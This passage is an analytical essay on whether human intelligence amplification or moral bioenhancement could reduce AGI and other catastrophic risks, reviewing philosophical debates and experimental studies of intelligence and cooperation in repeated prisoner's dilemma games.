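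Intelligence amplification might also increase people's capability more than their wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. This could happen with amplification because IQ is easier to measure than wisdom and would therefore be easier to raise. Persson and Savulescu have given a similar warning about cognitive enhancement. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* argued in 2026 that "unaligned" superintelligent humans might be even more dangerous than unaligned AI, because emotion and tribal loyalty drive humans.

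Benson-Tilsen's general answer is that each objection describes another hard problem that needs more brainpower. If society steers gifted people into dangerous research, somebody has to work out how to change that, and so far nobody has. Wisdom and good judgement are also difficult mental tasks, and more intelligent people might do them better. But this answer works only if the help comes before the harm, and people who might reform society's incentives at fifty will have chosen their first jobs under the old ones. Benson-Tilsen also doubts the sincerity of critics who think society uses intelligence for bad ends but don't spend their time trying to fix it. That may be a fair complaint, but it doesn't affect whether the critics are right.

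### Who rejects the assumptions

Both essays depend on strong assumptions about AI, which Benson-Tilsen states openly. He assumes that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI before alignment is solved, and that alignment is extremely difficult. He also assumes that people will keep pursuing AGI unless their reasons disappear or much stronger reasons outweigh them. He thinks AGI may well arrive within ten years but may also take many decades. He treats every advance in capabilities as harmful because it brings AGI closer.

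In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar says that an AI catastrophe is possible but very improbable, and he thinks it rational to assume that people will solve the problem of control. He does not want fear of catastrophe to delay the benefits of AI. If Agar is right, there is little AI risk for amplification to reduce, and speeding up capabilities research is mostly good.

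Others accept the danger but doubt that enhanced people are needed to deal with it. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a 2025 debate about Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant argued that alignment research is only a few years old and poorly funded, so it may need more time and money. Another doubted that enhancement would be enough, asking how a person with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. A third replied that nobody would have to control the machine if its designers could give it motives that matched humanity's.

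AI companies expect to get much of the extra brainpower from AI itself, an approach described in the title of a 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has proposed a "Plan A" that would pause development once AI surpasses the best human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, although Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve it in time. Machine researchers would be plentiful during such a pause, so enhanced humans might be most useful for checking the machines' work, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do at present.

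The case for amplification is therefore strongest if alignment is too hard for today's researchers and their AI tools but not for somewhat more intelligent people. Ordinary researchers do not need enhanced colleagues if they can solve it themselves, and if no human could solve it, enhanced people could help only by persuading the world not to build AGI.

### A race between two kinds of research

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs 40 units of work and capabilities 30, and that researchers complete 2 units of each per year. Alignment has more work left in this example because of an argument by the writer Wei Dai, which a commenter cites in a discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*, that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort. The table shows what happens if amplification speeds up the work from the start.

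| Effect of amplification | Alignment solved after | AGI possible after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 15 years |
| Both kinds of research 50 percent faster | 13.3 years | 10 years |
| Alignment 50 percent faster, capabilities 10 percent faster | 13.3 years | 13.6 years |

Without amplification, AGI becomes possible five years before anyone knows how to make it safe. If both kinds of research speed up by half, AGI still comes before alignment, and the danger arrives five years sooner. Alignment comes first only in the last case, by less than four months, and even then it would come second if capabilities research sped up by more than 12.5 percent.

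If amplification multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and that of capabilities research by *c*, alignment takes 40/(2*a*) years and capabilities 30/(2*c*). Alignment finishes first only if *a*/*c* is greater than 40/30, or about 1.33, so speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change which finishes first.

The same reasoning underlies differential technological development, the idea of holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. *Differential intellectual progress* applies the idea to research, recommending that work on AI safety outpace work on AI capability. Amplification that is open to everyone serves this purpose poorly because it speeds up whatever people already want to do. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect *a*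 to exceed *c* and reasons to expect the reverse, but measures neither.

The model assumes an immediate speed-up, which embryo selection could not provide, so it favours amplification in this respect. It also treats the two kinds of research as separate, but Benson-Tilsen points out that building an aligned AGI would require advances in capabilities. People who had solved alignment in theory could therefore still lose to a careless rival while trying to build one.

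Speeding up capabilities and alignment research equally could still help if governments also halted capabilities research. Suppose they halt it for four years while alignment research continues. Without amplification, AGI becomes possible after 19 years, a year before alignment is ready. If amplification makes both kinds of research 50 percent faster, the same halt delays AGI from year 10 to year 14, and alignment is ready after 13.3 years. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's combination of a halt and amplification. But without amplification, a halt of slightly more than five years would also be enough, as would permanently slowing capabilities research by just over a quarter.

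## Would it help more to strengthen moral motivation?

A halt to AI development lasts only while the companies and governments that agreed to it prefer restraint to winning. More intelligent people might write a better treaty but also find better ways to evade it. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu therefore want to improve people's motives as well. They first argued for moral bioenhancement in a 2008 paper and expanded the case in their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*.

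### From small groups to weapons of mass destruction

Persson and Savulescu think that because people evolved in small groups, the human sense of justice still largely extends only to members of one's own group. They quote the primatologist Frans de Waal, who believes that hostility to outsiders strengthened solidarity among insiders until morality emerged. They worry that one outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth, though they do not claim that people are becoming more violent. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as the wars of a typical tribal society.

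In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that many more people, perhaps millions, will acquire similar destructive power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Even if hardly anyone wants to use it, a very large population is bound to include someone who does.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could each cause a global catastrophe, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of deciding to do so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. A treatment that made each person ten times less likely to do so would reduce the yearly chance to just under 10 percent, but the chance over ten years would still be about 63 percent. Keeping the means away from nine-tenths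 of those people would reduce the risk by almost exactly the same amount.

The argument also depends on the claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Otherwise, well-meaning people could use the same technology to undo the damage. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so spread destructive power sooner. Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect until people find effective means of moral enhancement, and that the search for them is urgent.

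They call the outcome they most fear Ultimate Harm. Agar's *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* quotes their definition, an event that would make "worthwhile life forever impossible on this planet". This differs slightly from an existential catastrophe. A plague that killed every human but left other animals to flourish would be an existential catastrophe on most accounts, but not Ultimate Harm if animals' lives can be worthwhile.

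The book applies the argument to climate change as well as to weapons. The danger from weapons comes from a few exceptionally malicious or reckless people, whereas the danger from climate change comes from billions of ordinary people who each do a little damage. According to Philosophy Now's account of the book's reasoning, it is irrational for one person to hold back unless they can trust enough others to do the same. Persson and Savulescu hope that more altruism and a stronger sense of justice would make people more willing to sacrifice for strangers. A modest change in most people could therefore help with the climate, but protection against weapons requires changing the worst few.

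Persson and Savulescu offer two reasons to think that biological intervention could change these traits. Identical twins have a strikingly similar sense of justice, and women seem on average to be more empathetic and less physically aggressive than men. They suggest making men in general more like the men who already resemble women in these respects. The sex difference is weak evidence by itself, because boys and girls also grow up with different expectations. Even if a trait has a clear biological basis, there may be no drug that changes it safely.

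### Is it easier to harm than to help?

The British philosopher John Harris, the most persistent critic of Persson and Savulescu, rejects their claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. They had cited a student who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007, and said it was almost never possible to save that many in the same time. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris answers with the case of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Harris also points to smallpox vaccination, which has saved vast numbers of people. The vaccine took a long time to develop, but so did the semi-automatic handgun.

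Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody had put them in danger. Such opportunities are rare, but any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. They add that the World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, whereas someone who released a modified virus could kill as many people as eradication saved, much faster and with less medical knowledge.

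They also have a more general explanation. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. A rescuer who restores one condition can't take credit for all the good years that follow, but a killer takes all of them away. Harris objects that a good person could save the world just as quickly by killing the person about to destroy it. But that rescue protects the world only until the next threat, whereas the destruction would have been permanent.

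Persson and Savulescu have the better argument about what one person can do, but it does not follow that motives are the best thing to change. They themselves note that pilots, doctors and chefs hold hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing this power. Locking up dangerous drugs protects patients whether or not their doctors are altruistic.

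Persson and Savulescu rely less on malice in their more recent *On the Prospects of Longtermism* (2024). They accept the philosopher William MacAskill's point that people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. They reply that harm is easier to do than good, so the accidental effects of people's actions are likely to be harmful. This argument fits AI companies better than the example of a terrorist does, since a company can cause a catastrophe without wanting to. Stronger moral motivation might make such companies more careful, but they would still need to know which precautions work.

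### Missing knowledge or missing motivation

Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry but expects extra intelligence to help people with good aims most. Persson and Savulescu think that because destruction takes less understanding, faster science will enable more people to cause it. Both could be right, since each new discovery in virology might help vaccine makers more than terrorists and still enable more people to start a pandemic.

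Benson-Tilsen thinks dangerous people mostly lack understanding, so he expects abler AI researchers to recognise the danger. He also argues that values depend on understanding, and that persuading a society to adopt better ones is a hard intellectual task. Persson and Savulescu instead emphasise weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one should. They suggest that this is why morals have improved so little compared with technology since the time of Confucius and Socrates.

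They also disagree about how far a well-meaning majority can protect itself. Benson-Tilsen hopes that wide access to enhancement would help the majority restrain the few. This is plausible when the few are a large AI company, but less reassuring if one person can do irreversible damage before anyone notices.

Altruism alone might not help the two executives in the AI race. If neither knows how to make a powerful AI safe, becoming more altruistic will not give them that knowledge. It could even make the race worse if each believed the other would be more careless with the technology, because both would feel a duty to win.

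Benson-Tilsen partly concedes the point about motivation in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One possible harm he lists is that amplification would speed up changes in values less than AI research, because such changes may depend less on new ideas. He also notes that society seldom rewards long-term altruism, and that people who see others behaving badly have less reason to think honesty will benefit them.

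Persson and Savulescu support cognitive enhancement, but Harris reads them as wanting to postpone it. He warns that people would die in the meantime from diseases that faster science might have cured. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear could also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that putting moral enhancement first could hold it back. Persson and Savulescu reply that wanting such a delay would be incoherent, since they need the science too. They would pursue both kinds of enhancement and direct some of the faster research towards moral bioenhancement. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the dangerous discoveries could still come first.

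### Freedom and moral reasoning

Harris takes his main objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand "though free to fall". Harris thinks good conduct has no merit unless the person could have chosen otherwise, and he would not want to give up freedom for survival.

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement need not make people less free. If people can be free even though prior causes determine their choices, someone who acts well because of a drug is as free as someone who is good by nature. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no drug can fully determine it either. In both cases, they expect enhanced people to act for the same reasons as the most moral people today.

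The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this overlooks who controls the treatment. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, he argues that freedom is also a relation between people. A teacher who tries to improve a child's character must be able to give reasons, and the child may eventually answer back. Someone who changes another person's brain chemistry doesn't need to give any reasons. Sparrow accepts that people who choose such a drug for themselves may become more autonomous, so his objection applies mainly to treatment that others impose.

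The two sides test their views on an imaginary computer, the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to decide to commit an atrocity such as murder, torture or rape. Sparrow compares people under the machine to the slaves of a kindly master, who are unfree even if he never gives them an order, because he could give one. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine, and argue that the freedom to torture a child matters very little compared with the harm to the child. But they do not expect anyone to build such a machine, and they do not count it as moral enhancement, because it blocks bad decisions without improving anyone's motives.

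Harris also doubts that motives can be improved without better reasoning. He says racism usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they argue that a person can know a prejudice is false and still feel it. They want people to feel more sympathy in response to good reasons for it, so a drug that clouded judgement would not meet their aim. Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* by distinguishing an enhancement that ensures better morality from one that only makes people more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters because a fanatic may already be highly motivated to do what he wrongly thinks is right.

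Sparrow adds that drugs can change how people feel without making them respond to the right reasons. Whisky, for example, may give someone the courage to do the right thing on one occasion and the wrong thing on the next. He says a drug would have to be very good to make people brave only in a just cause.

Finally, Harris draws on the astronomer Martin Rees to argue that incompetent people may cause a global disaster without any ill will. He adds that moral enhancement cannot divert an asteroid. Persson and Savulescu accept both points, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for removing the danger, not sufficient.

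### Politics and technology

Sparrow also doubts that moral bioenhancement is necessary. He thinks war, terrorism and climate change arise mostly from economic and political inequality, and that removing the rewards for selfish and short-sighted behaviour would do more good than drugs. He notes that some societies have dealt with many of these threats for long periods without changing anyone's biology. Persson and Savulescu could reply that selfish people will resist such reforms, but that objection also applies to moral bioenhancement.

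The treatment would also create new political dangers, because a government that could reliably alter motives could make its citizens docile. Sparrow expects this to be easier than making them act for the right reasons. To prevent it, a country would need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respect one another's rights, and he argues that a country with all of these would probably not need the treatment.

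Successful moral enhancement could also undermine political equality. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Sparrow (2014) imagines a society that can identify which citizens are biologically more moral. Those citizens would have a plausible claim to more political power, since they would be more likely to govern in the public interest. They might also prefer to cooperate only with one another, because they could trust each other without costly checks, and ordinary people would then lose access to many of society's benefits. Failed enhancement could be worse, because rulers could claim that a bogus treatment had made them better than everyone else, and moral character is hard to measure, so it would be difficult to prove them wrong.

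*An Unfit Future* (Coyne, 2018) criticizes the account of technology that underlies the case for enhancement. Persson and Savulescu worry that people will misuse powerful tools. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, Coyne argues that this view oversimplifies the ecological crisis, because technologies belong to larger systems that influence how people use them. For example, the likelihood that anyone will fire a nuclear weapon depends partly on the military system around it. Much environmental damage also comes from ordinary purchases, whose effects occur in distant factories and landfill sites or appear only years later.

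Coyne's objection is most convincing where the harmful choice is the normal one. A deeply altruistic commuter in a town without buses will probably still drive to work. But altruistic voters might be more willing to pay for buses, so changing motives could help change the system. The objection therefore gives a reason to doubt that changing motives would be enough, but it does not show that motives are irrelevant.

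### Who would take the treatment, and who would design it?

The people most likely to cause Ultimate Harm are the least likely to volunteer for moral improvement. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, this is why Persson and Savulescu originally favoured compulsion.

Voluntary treatment faces a similar problem with climate change, as Sparrow explains. Climate change is a collective action problem, and so is getting enough people to undergo treatment. Treatment has drawbacks for the person who undergoes it. If few other people do so, one more altruist will make no difference to the climate, and if enough people do, the climate will be safe without one more. Selfish people therefore have no reason to undergo treatment in either case.

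Enough people might still want the treatment for other reasons. One commenter on a 2014 blog post by Alexander Andersson, a philosophy student, suggested that people would take it to get a job, because employers would prefer morally enhanced doctors, teachers and police officers. Another compared it to nicotine patches, which smokers use because they want to quit but cannot. Checking whether someone has had a treatment might also be easier than monitoring thousands of everyday choices. These arguments are somewhat persuasive for climate change, which does not require everyone to take part, but such incentives would offer little protection against a terrorist who does not want one of these jobs. Employers may also want loyalty more than morality, and governments may want obedience.

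Andersson's post *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* raises a problem with designing a moral enhancement programme. If people are too morally deficient to deal with climate change, those who plan and supervise the programme will be deficient too. If they are good enough to run it well, the case for it is weaker. Lederberg raised much the same doubt about Muller's breeding plan.

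The philosopher Owen Schaefer replied in the comments that this would rule out moral education as well, since imperfect adults bring up children. He also suggested that people may judge well most of the time but occasionally fail catastrophically, in which case they could use their good judgement to prevent those failures. The second point is a good answer if the failures come from anger or temptation, because people can plan for those when they are calm. It is less convincing if the fault is a lasting bias towards one's own group, which would also affect the planning.

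### When empathy favours one side

Increasing empathy could make such a bias worse. People tend to feel most for those whose suffering they can see, and Persson and Savulescu concede that this sympathy often comes at the expense of people suffering far away. A soldier who cares more about his comrades may fight harder. If two countries were racing to build powerful AI, greater loyalty among their citizens could make both more willing to take risks to win.

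Sparrow makes a similar point about MDMA (ecstasy), which encourages compassion but could lead people to neglect distant strangers or general principles. A judge overcome by sympathy might acquit a plainly guilty defendant. Agar expects nearly any biomedical attempt to substantially improve moral motivation to have such side effects, because strengthening one part of moral thinking could unbalance the rest.

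In response, Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening the sense of justice along with altruism. They expect this to weaken family ties somewhat, which they welcome where those ties lead to nepotism. But opposing sides in a dispute often disagree about what justice requires. Another of Andersson's commenters observed that India tends to see climate change as a matter of colonialism and fairness, while the United States treats it as a pollution problem. If both cared more about justice, they might find it harder to compromise.

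*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious people but increase the threat from others. For example, someone who believed that humanity causes more suffering than it prevents might become more determined to wipe out humanity if he felt that suffering more keenly.

### What drugs have done in trials

Sotala noted in *Book review* (2012) that *Unfit for the Future* spends only one chapter on moral enhancement and names few concrete methods. Its best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in childbirth and breastfeeding. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that a nasal spray of oxytocin made people more trusting. Volunteers chose how much money to send to a stranger, who received triple that amount and could return some or keep it all. Of 29 people who inhaled oxytocin,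 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 who inhaled a placebo.

Later research did not support this. In 2015 Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough combined the results of attempts to repeat the experiment and found no reliable effect. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues then published a plan for a much larger replication, ran it with 677 participants, and reported in 2020 that oxytocin did not increase trust overall. A further analysis found tentative evidence of an effect among people who were not inclined to trust others, but a new trial would be needed to confirm it.

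Unpublished failures probably made the early evidence look better than it was. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues reviewed eight oxytocin studies that their laboratory had run on 453 people. The laboratory had published five papers from these studies, only one of which reported no effect. When the researchers combined all their data, the average effect was not reliably different from zero.

Even if oxytocin worked, trust might be the wrong target, since a more trusting person is also easier to cheat. Some trials suggest that the hormone makes people favour their own group. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that Dutch men who had inhaled it were less willing to sacrifice a person with a Dutch name than one with an Arab or German name to save five others. Men who had inhaled a placebo made no such distinction. Agar fears this kind of side effect, but the evidence for it also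 comes from small studies and needs the same caution as the original finding about trust.

The evidence on selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, is more encouraging but still limited. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of the SSRI citalopram made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, at least when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid. The drug also made them more likely to accept an unfair share of a sum of money. Whether either change is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian might think it wrong to let several people die to spare one, and someone who accepts unfair treatment may be forgiving or merely compliant. Andersson similarly suggests that people who refuse unfair offers may be irritable rather than especially just.

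In a later experiment, Crockett's group offered volunteers money in return for electric shocks, some to themselves and some to a stranger. Volunteers on citalopram gave up more money to prevent shocks to the stranger, which is closer to what Persson and Savulescu want. But they also gave up more to prevent shocks to themselves, and the experiment tested one dose in a laboratory.

Tony Butler and colleagues tested whether an SSRI changes behaviour outside the laboratory. They gave sertraline or a placebo to more than 600 Australian men with a history of impulsive violence and followed their criminal records. The drug did not clearly reduce violent offending overall, although the men who received it committed fewer domestic violence offences. These men had volunteered for treatment, and impulsive violence has little in common with the planning that a biological attack would require.

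## Do more intelligent groups cooperate more in experiments?

The drug trials give little reason to expect that improving people's motives would make them much more cooperative. Greater intelligence might help even without better motives, because more intelligent people may see more clearly what they will lose if trust breaks down. Economists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of many rounds in which each player gains in the current round by defecting, but both do better over time if they keep cooperating.

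Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative*, analysed 36 studies of this game run at universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared cooperation rates with each university's average score on the SAT, a test that many American colleges use in admissions. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in the average score, and the pattern held up under several statistical checks. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had advised players to be patient and perceptive, and Jones suggests that more intelligent groups do this without being told. He later made a similar argument about nations.

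However, comparing colleges cannot isolate the effect of intelligence. Students at a college with high SAT scores may also come from richer families, know more game theory or have more reason to trust one another. Experimenters at different colleges may have used different payoffs or numbers of rounds, and researchers can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded. The SAT average also describes the whole college rather than the students who took part. Comparing these averages cannot show whether able people cooperate more with everyone or only with one another.

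### Sorting students by test score

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016; final version 2019) avoided most of these problems by comparing students at the same university. The experiments took place mainly at the University of Warwick. Students first took a Raven test, a common measure of reasoning ability in which people complete abstract patterns. The researchers split them at the median score and invited the two halves back to separate sessions. The halves did not differ significantly in personality or cultural background, and hardly any students guessed the basis for the split.

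In each session the students played for 30 or 45 minutes, moving to a new anonymous partner whenever a game ended. After every round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. The probability that it did, called the continuation probability (δ), was 0.75 in the main version, so a game lasted four rounds on average. The table shows how many points a player earned in a round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
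|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

Each point was worth 0.4 of a penny, so a student who betrayed a cooperative partner gained less than a penny in that round.

Whether betrayal pays over a whole game depends on δ. Suppose both players follow a strategy called Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a player who keeps cooperating can expect 48/(1 − δ) points. One who defects at once earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, which comes to 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

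48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08.

With δ at 0.75, a player can expect 192 points from cooperating and 125 from defecting immediately. Proto and colleagues also ran a version with δ at 0.5, where the figures are 96 and 75. Lasting cooperation was therefore an equilibrium in both versions, meaning neither player could gain by abandoning it alone. But constant defection was also an equilibrium, because someone who cooperates with a determined defector earns 12 points instead of 25. The equilibrium a group reached depended on what its members expected of one another.

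Cooperation was still sustainable at the lower value of δ, but it was riskier. If a share *p* of partners play Grim Trigger and the rest always defect, then with δ at 0.75, Grim Trigger earns an average of 48*p* + 21.75(1 − *p*) points per round, and constant defection earns 31.25*p* + 25(1 − *p*). Grim Trigger does better if *p* is above about 16 percent. With δ at 0.5, that threshold rises to about 38 percent, so a student had to be much more confident that others would cooperate.

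### How the groups diverged

The study had 792 participants across all its versions, but only 130 took part in the main comparison, in four high-scoring and four low-scoring sessions. The two sets of groups cooperated at similar rates in the early games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups and stayed near 40 percent in the low-scoring ones.

Proto and colleagues estimate that by the last five games, 44 percent of the low scorers always defected, compared with 4 percent of the high scorers. This cost the low scorers money, because in their sessions constant defection earned an average of 29 points per round, while strategies that cooperated with cooperative partners earned 36. Some of the gap between the groups came from practice, since high scorers decided faster and played more games. But after an equal number of games, 43 percent of low scorers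 and 21 percent of high scorers always defected.

Low scorers were somewhat more likely than high scorers to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. The other player usually retaliated, so a small difference in the number of these defections led to a large difference in cooperation. The high scorers do not seem to have been kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. High scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected.

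Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. In an experiment by the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues, volunteers read out letters from one side of a display and had to switch sides when a minus sign appeared. People with lower test scores were more likely to ignore the sign, even if they could explain what it meant. A student who intends to keep cooperating may likewise forget the plan when they could gain two extra points.

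The researchers developed this explanation after seeing their first results, then tested it on other games. If low scorers lose sight of a long-term plan when a short-term gain distracts them, they should do as well as high scorers in games without such a gain. In the Stag Hunt, each player earns 48 points if both choose "stag" and 25 for choosing "hare", whatever the partner does. A player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Once both choose stag, neither can gain by switching, even for one round. Both high-scoring and low-scoring groups soon settled on stag and stayed there. In another game, where a player could gain four points by abandoning a compromise, the high scorers again did better.

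If each of the two executives in the AI race would keep to a slowdown once sure that the other would too, they are in something like a Stag Hunt. The experiment gives little reason to think that more intelligent executives would cooperate better in that game. Intelligence helped the students with a different problem, resisting a temptation for the sake of later rewards.

Even then, higher intelligence did not reliably increase cooperation. When Proto and colleagues lowered δ to 0.5, with 110 other students, cooperation in the low-scoring groups fell from about 50 percent to very little. It also declined or stayed roughly level in three of the four high-scoring sessions, but rose in the fourth. The researchers set that session aside as an anomaly and concluded that the two groups behaved alike. Because they excluded a quarter of the high-scoring sessions, it is safer to say that the advantage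 became much smaller and less dependable.

Many of these students were probably responding sensibly to the people around them. In the last games with δ at 0.5, about 23 percent of low scorers used strategies that rewarded cooperation, well below the 38 percent needed for such strategies to earn more than defecting. Among high scorers the figure was about 40 percent, so cooperating and defecting earned almost the same. Students in either group could therefore have understood the game and still defected.

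Personality had less lasting effects than intelligence. The researchers sorted another 114 students by Agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups began with a cooperation rate about 10 percentage points higher, but most of the difference disappeared with experience. Altruism could make little difference in this game because the threat of retaliation gave even selfish students a reason to cooperate. Groups that scored high on Conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because cautious people did not want to risk earning only 12 points.

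### What happened in mixed groups

Outside a laboratory, people seldom interact only with others of similar ability. The Warwick researchers also ran sessions that mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, but did not differ significantly between the high-scoring and mixed sessions. A student with a given test score earned about three points less per round in a low-scoring session than in a mixed one. These results are some of the best experimental support for the claim that a person benefits from the ability of others. They also suggest that most of the benefit comes from having some able partners, and that adding more may bring little further gain.

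*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) examined mixing more closely in an experiment with 214 students in Heidelberg. It used the same payoffs, with δ at 0.75, and assigned about half the students to mixed groups and half to groups separated by score. Cooperation and average earnings were higher overall in the mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round, while the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more and earned 2.5 points more per round. Low scorers therefore gained more from mixing than high scorers lost. After the twentieth game, the high-scoring groups no longer had a significant advantage over the mixed groups, but the low-scoring groups remained behind.

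The low-scoring groups in Heidelberg learned to cooperate, but more slowly and less completely than the others, whereas similar groups in Warwick stayed near 40 percent cooperation under the same payoffs. Low test scores evidently do not limit a group to a fixed level of cooperation.

High scorers became less forgiving when they played in mixed groups, where they were less likely to cooperate after a partner had defected alone. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players make two kinds of mistake. A player may lose track of the plan, for example by forgetting what the partner has just done, or may remember it and carelessly press the wrong button. The researchers expect intelligence to matter most for the first kind, which depends more on working memory.

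Even rare mistakes can ruin an unforgiving strategy. Suppose two people play Grim Trigger for four rounds and each makes a mistake in 2 percent of rounds. The chance that neither makes one is 0.98^8, or about 85 percent. At a 10 percent error rate, it falls to 43 percent. As mistakes become more common, cooperating becomes less profitable, and players in the model adopt harsher strategies, including constant defection. The students' choices fitted this prediction. But when the experimenter introduced the errors in earlier experiments, players became more lenient, possibly because they knew their partners were not to blame.

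This explanation suggests that there are easier ways to increase cooperation than changing anyone's intelligence. In Heidelberg, cooperation rose when the researchers changed who played with whom, although nobody became more intelligent. If mistakes are the main problem, written plans, reminders or a rule that forgives a first offence might also help.

### Choosing a whole strategy in advance

An experiment at Purdue University removed these mistakes. In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) studied 394 students who each played 25 games. Before each game, students chose one of ten complete strategies, such as Grim Trigger, constant defection or Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A computer carried out the chosen strategy exactly, so nobody could forget a plan or give in to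 temptation halfway through.

Cognitive ability did not predict cooperation in Gill and Rosokha (2022). In the working-paper version, they estimate that a test score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.3 percentage points more cooperation, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The payoffs had a large effect by comparison. Some students could earn 32 points for mutual cooperation, some 40 and others 48. By the formula above, cooperation is sustainable at these payoffs if δ is at least 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08 respectively, and δ was 0.75 throughout. Students who could earn 48 points chose strategies that cooperated about 20 percentage points more than those of students who could earn only 32.

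Gill and Rosokha's ability test had only 11 questions, and a short test makes a real relationship harder to detect. They also did not sort students by ability, so they did not test whether a whole group of high scorers would cooperate more. Their null result is compatible with the Warwick and Heidelberg results if intelligence helps mainly by preventing mistakes, as Proto and colleagues believe. If able people cooperated more because they saw the value of a cooperative strategy, the higher scorers at Purdue should have chosen such strategies more often, but they did not.

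Gill and Rosokha (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* and found that students with higher ability scores were more likely to reason at "level 2". A level-1 player assumes that others choose strategies at random and picks the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that others are at level 1 and picks the best reply to that. Level-2 reasoning does not necessarily favour cooperation, because a player who expects others to defect does best by defecting too.

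Trust did predict cooperation at Purdue, though weakly. By the end, students who scored one standard deviation higher on trust chose strategies that cooperated about two percentage points more. Trusting students gave more weight to good experiences than to bad ones, while distrustful students did the opposite. Gill and Rosokha then simulated groups made up only of trusting or only of distrustful players. Both kinds of group started at the same level of cooperation, but their levels were far apart by the end. Sorting people can thus turn a small difference between individuals into a large one between groups, which may have enlarged the gap at Warwick.

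### Working in teams

Humanity also needs people who can solve problems together, and the evidence that cognitive ability helps them do so is mixed too. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had more than 600 people play a game in pairs. In each round, players could pay to improve the team's skill and then choose between a joint task and a safe individual one. The investment was worthwhile only if both chose the joint task. Cognitive ability had only weak effects. Pairs did better if they were good at reading other people's mental states, measured by how well they judged emotions from photographs of eyes. Pairs whose average score on that test was one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to reach a fully efficient result, from a base of 43 percent. The joint task was a form of Stag Hunt, a game in which intelligence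 had also made little difference at Warwick.

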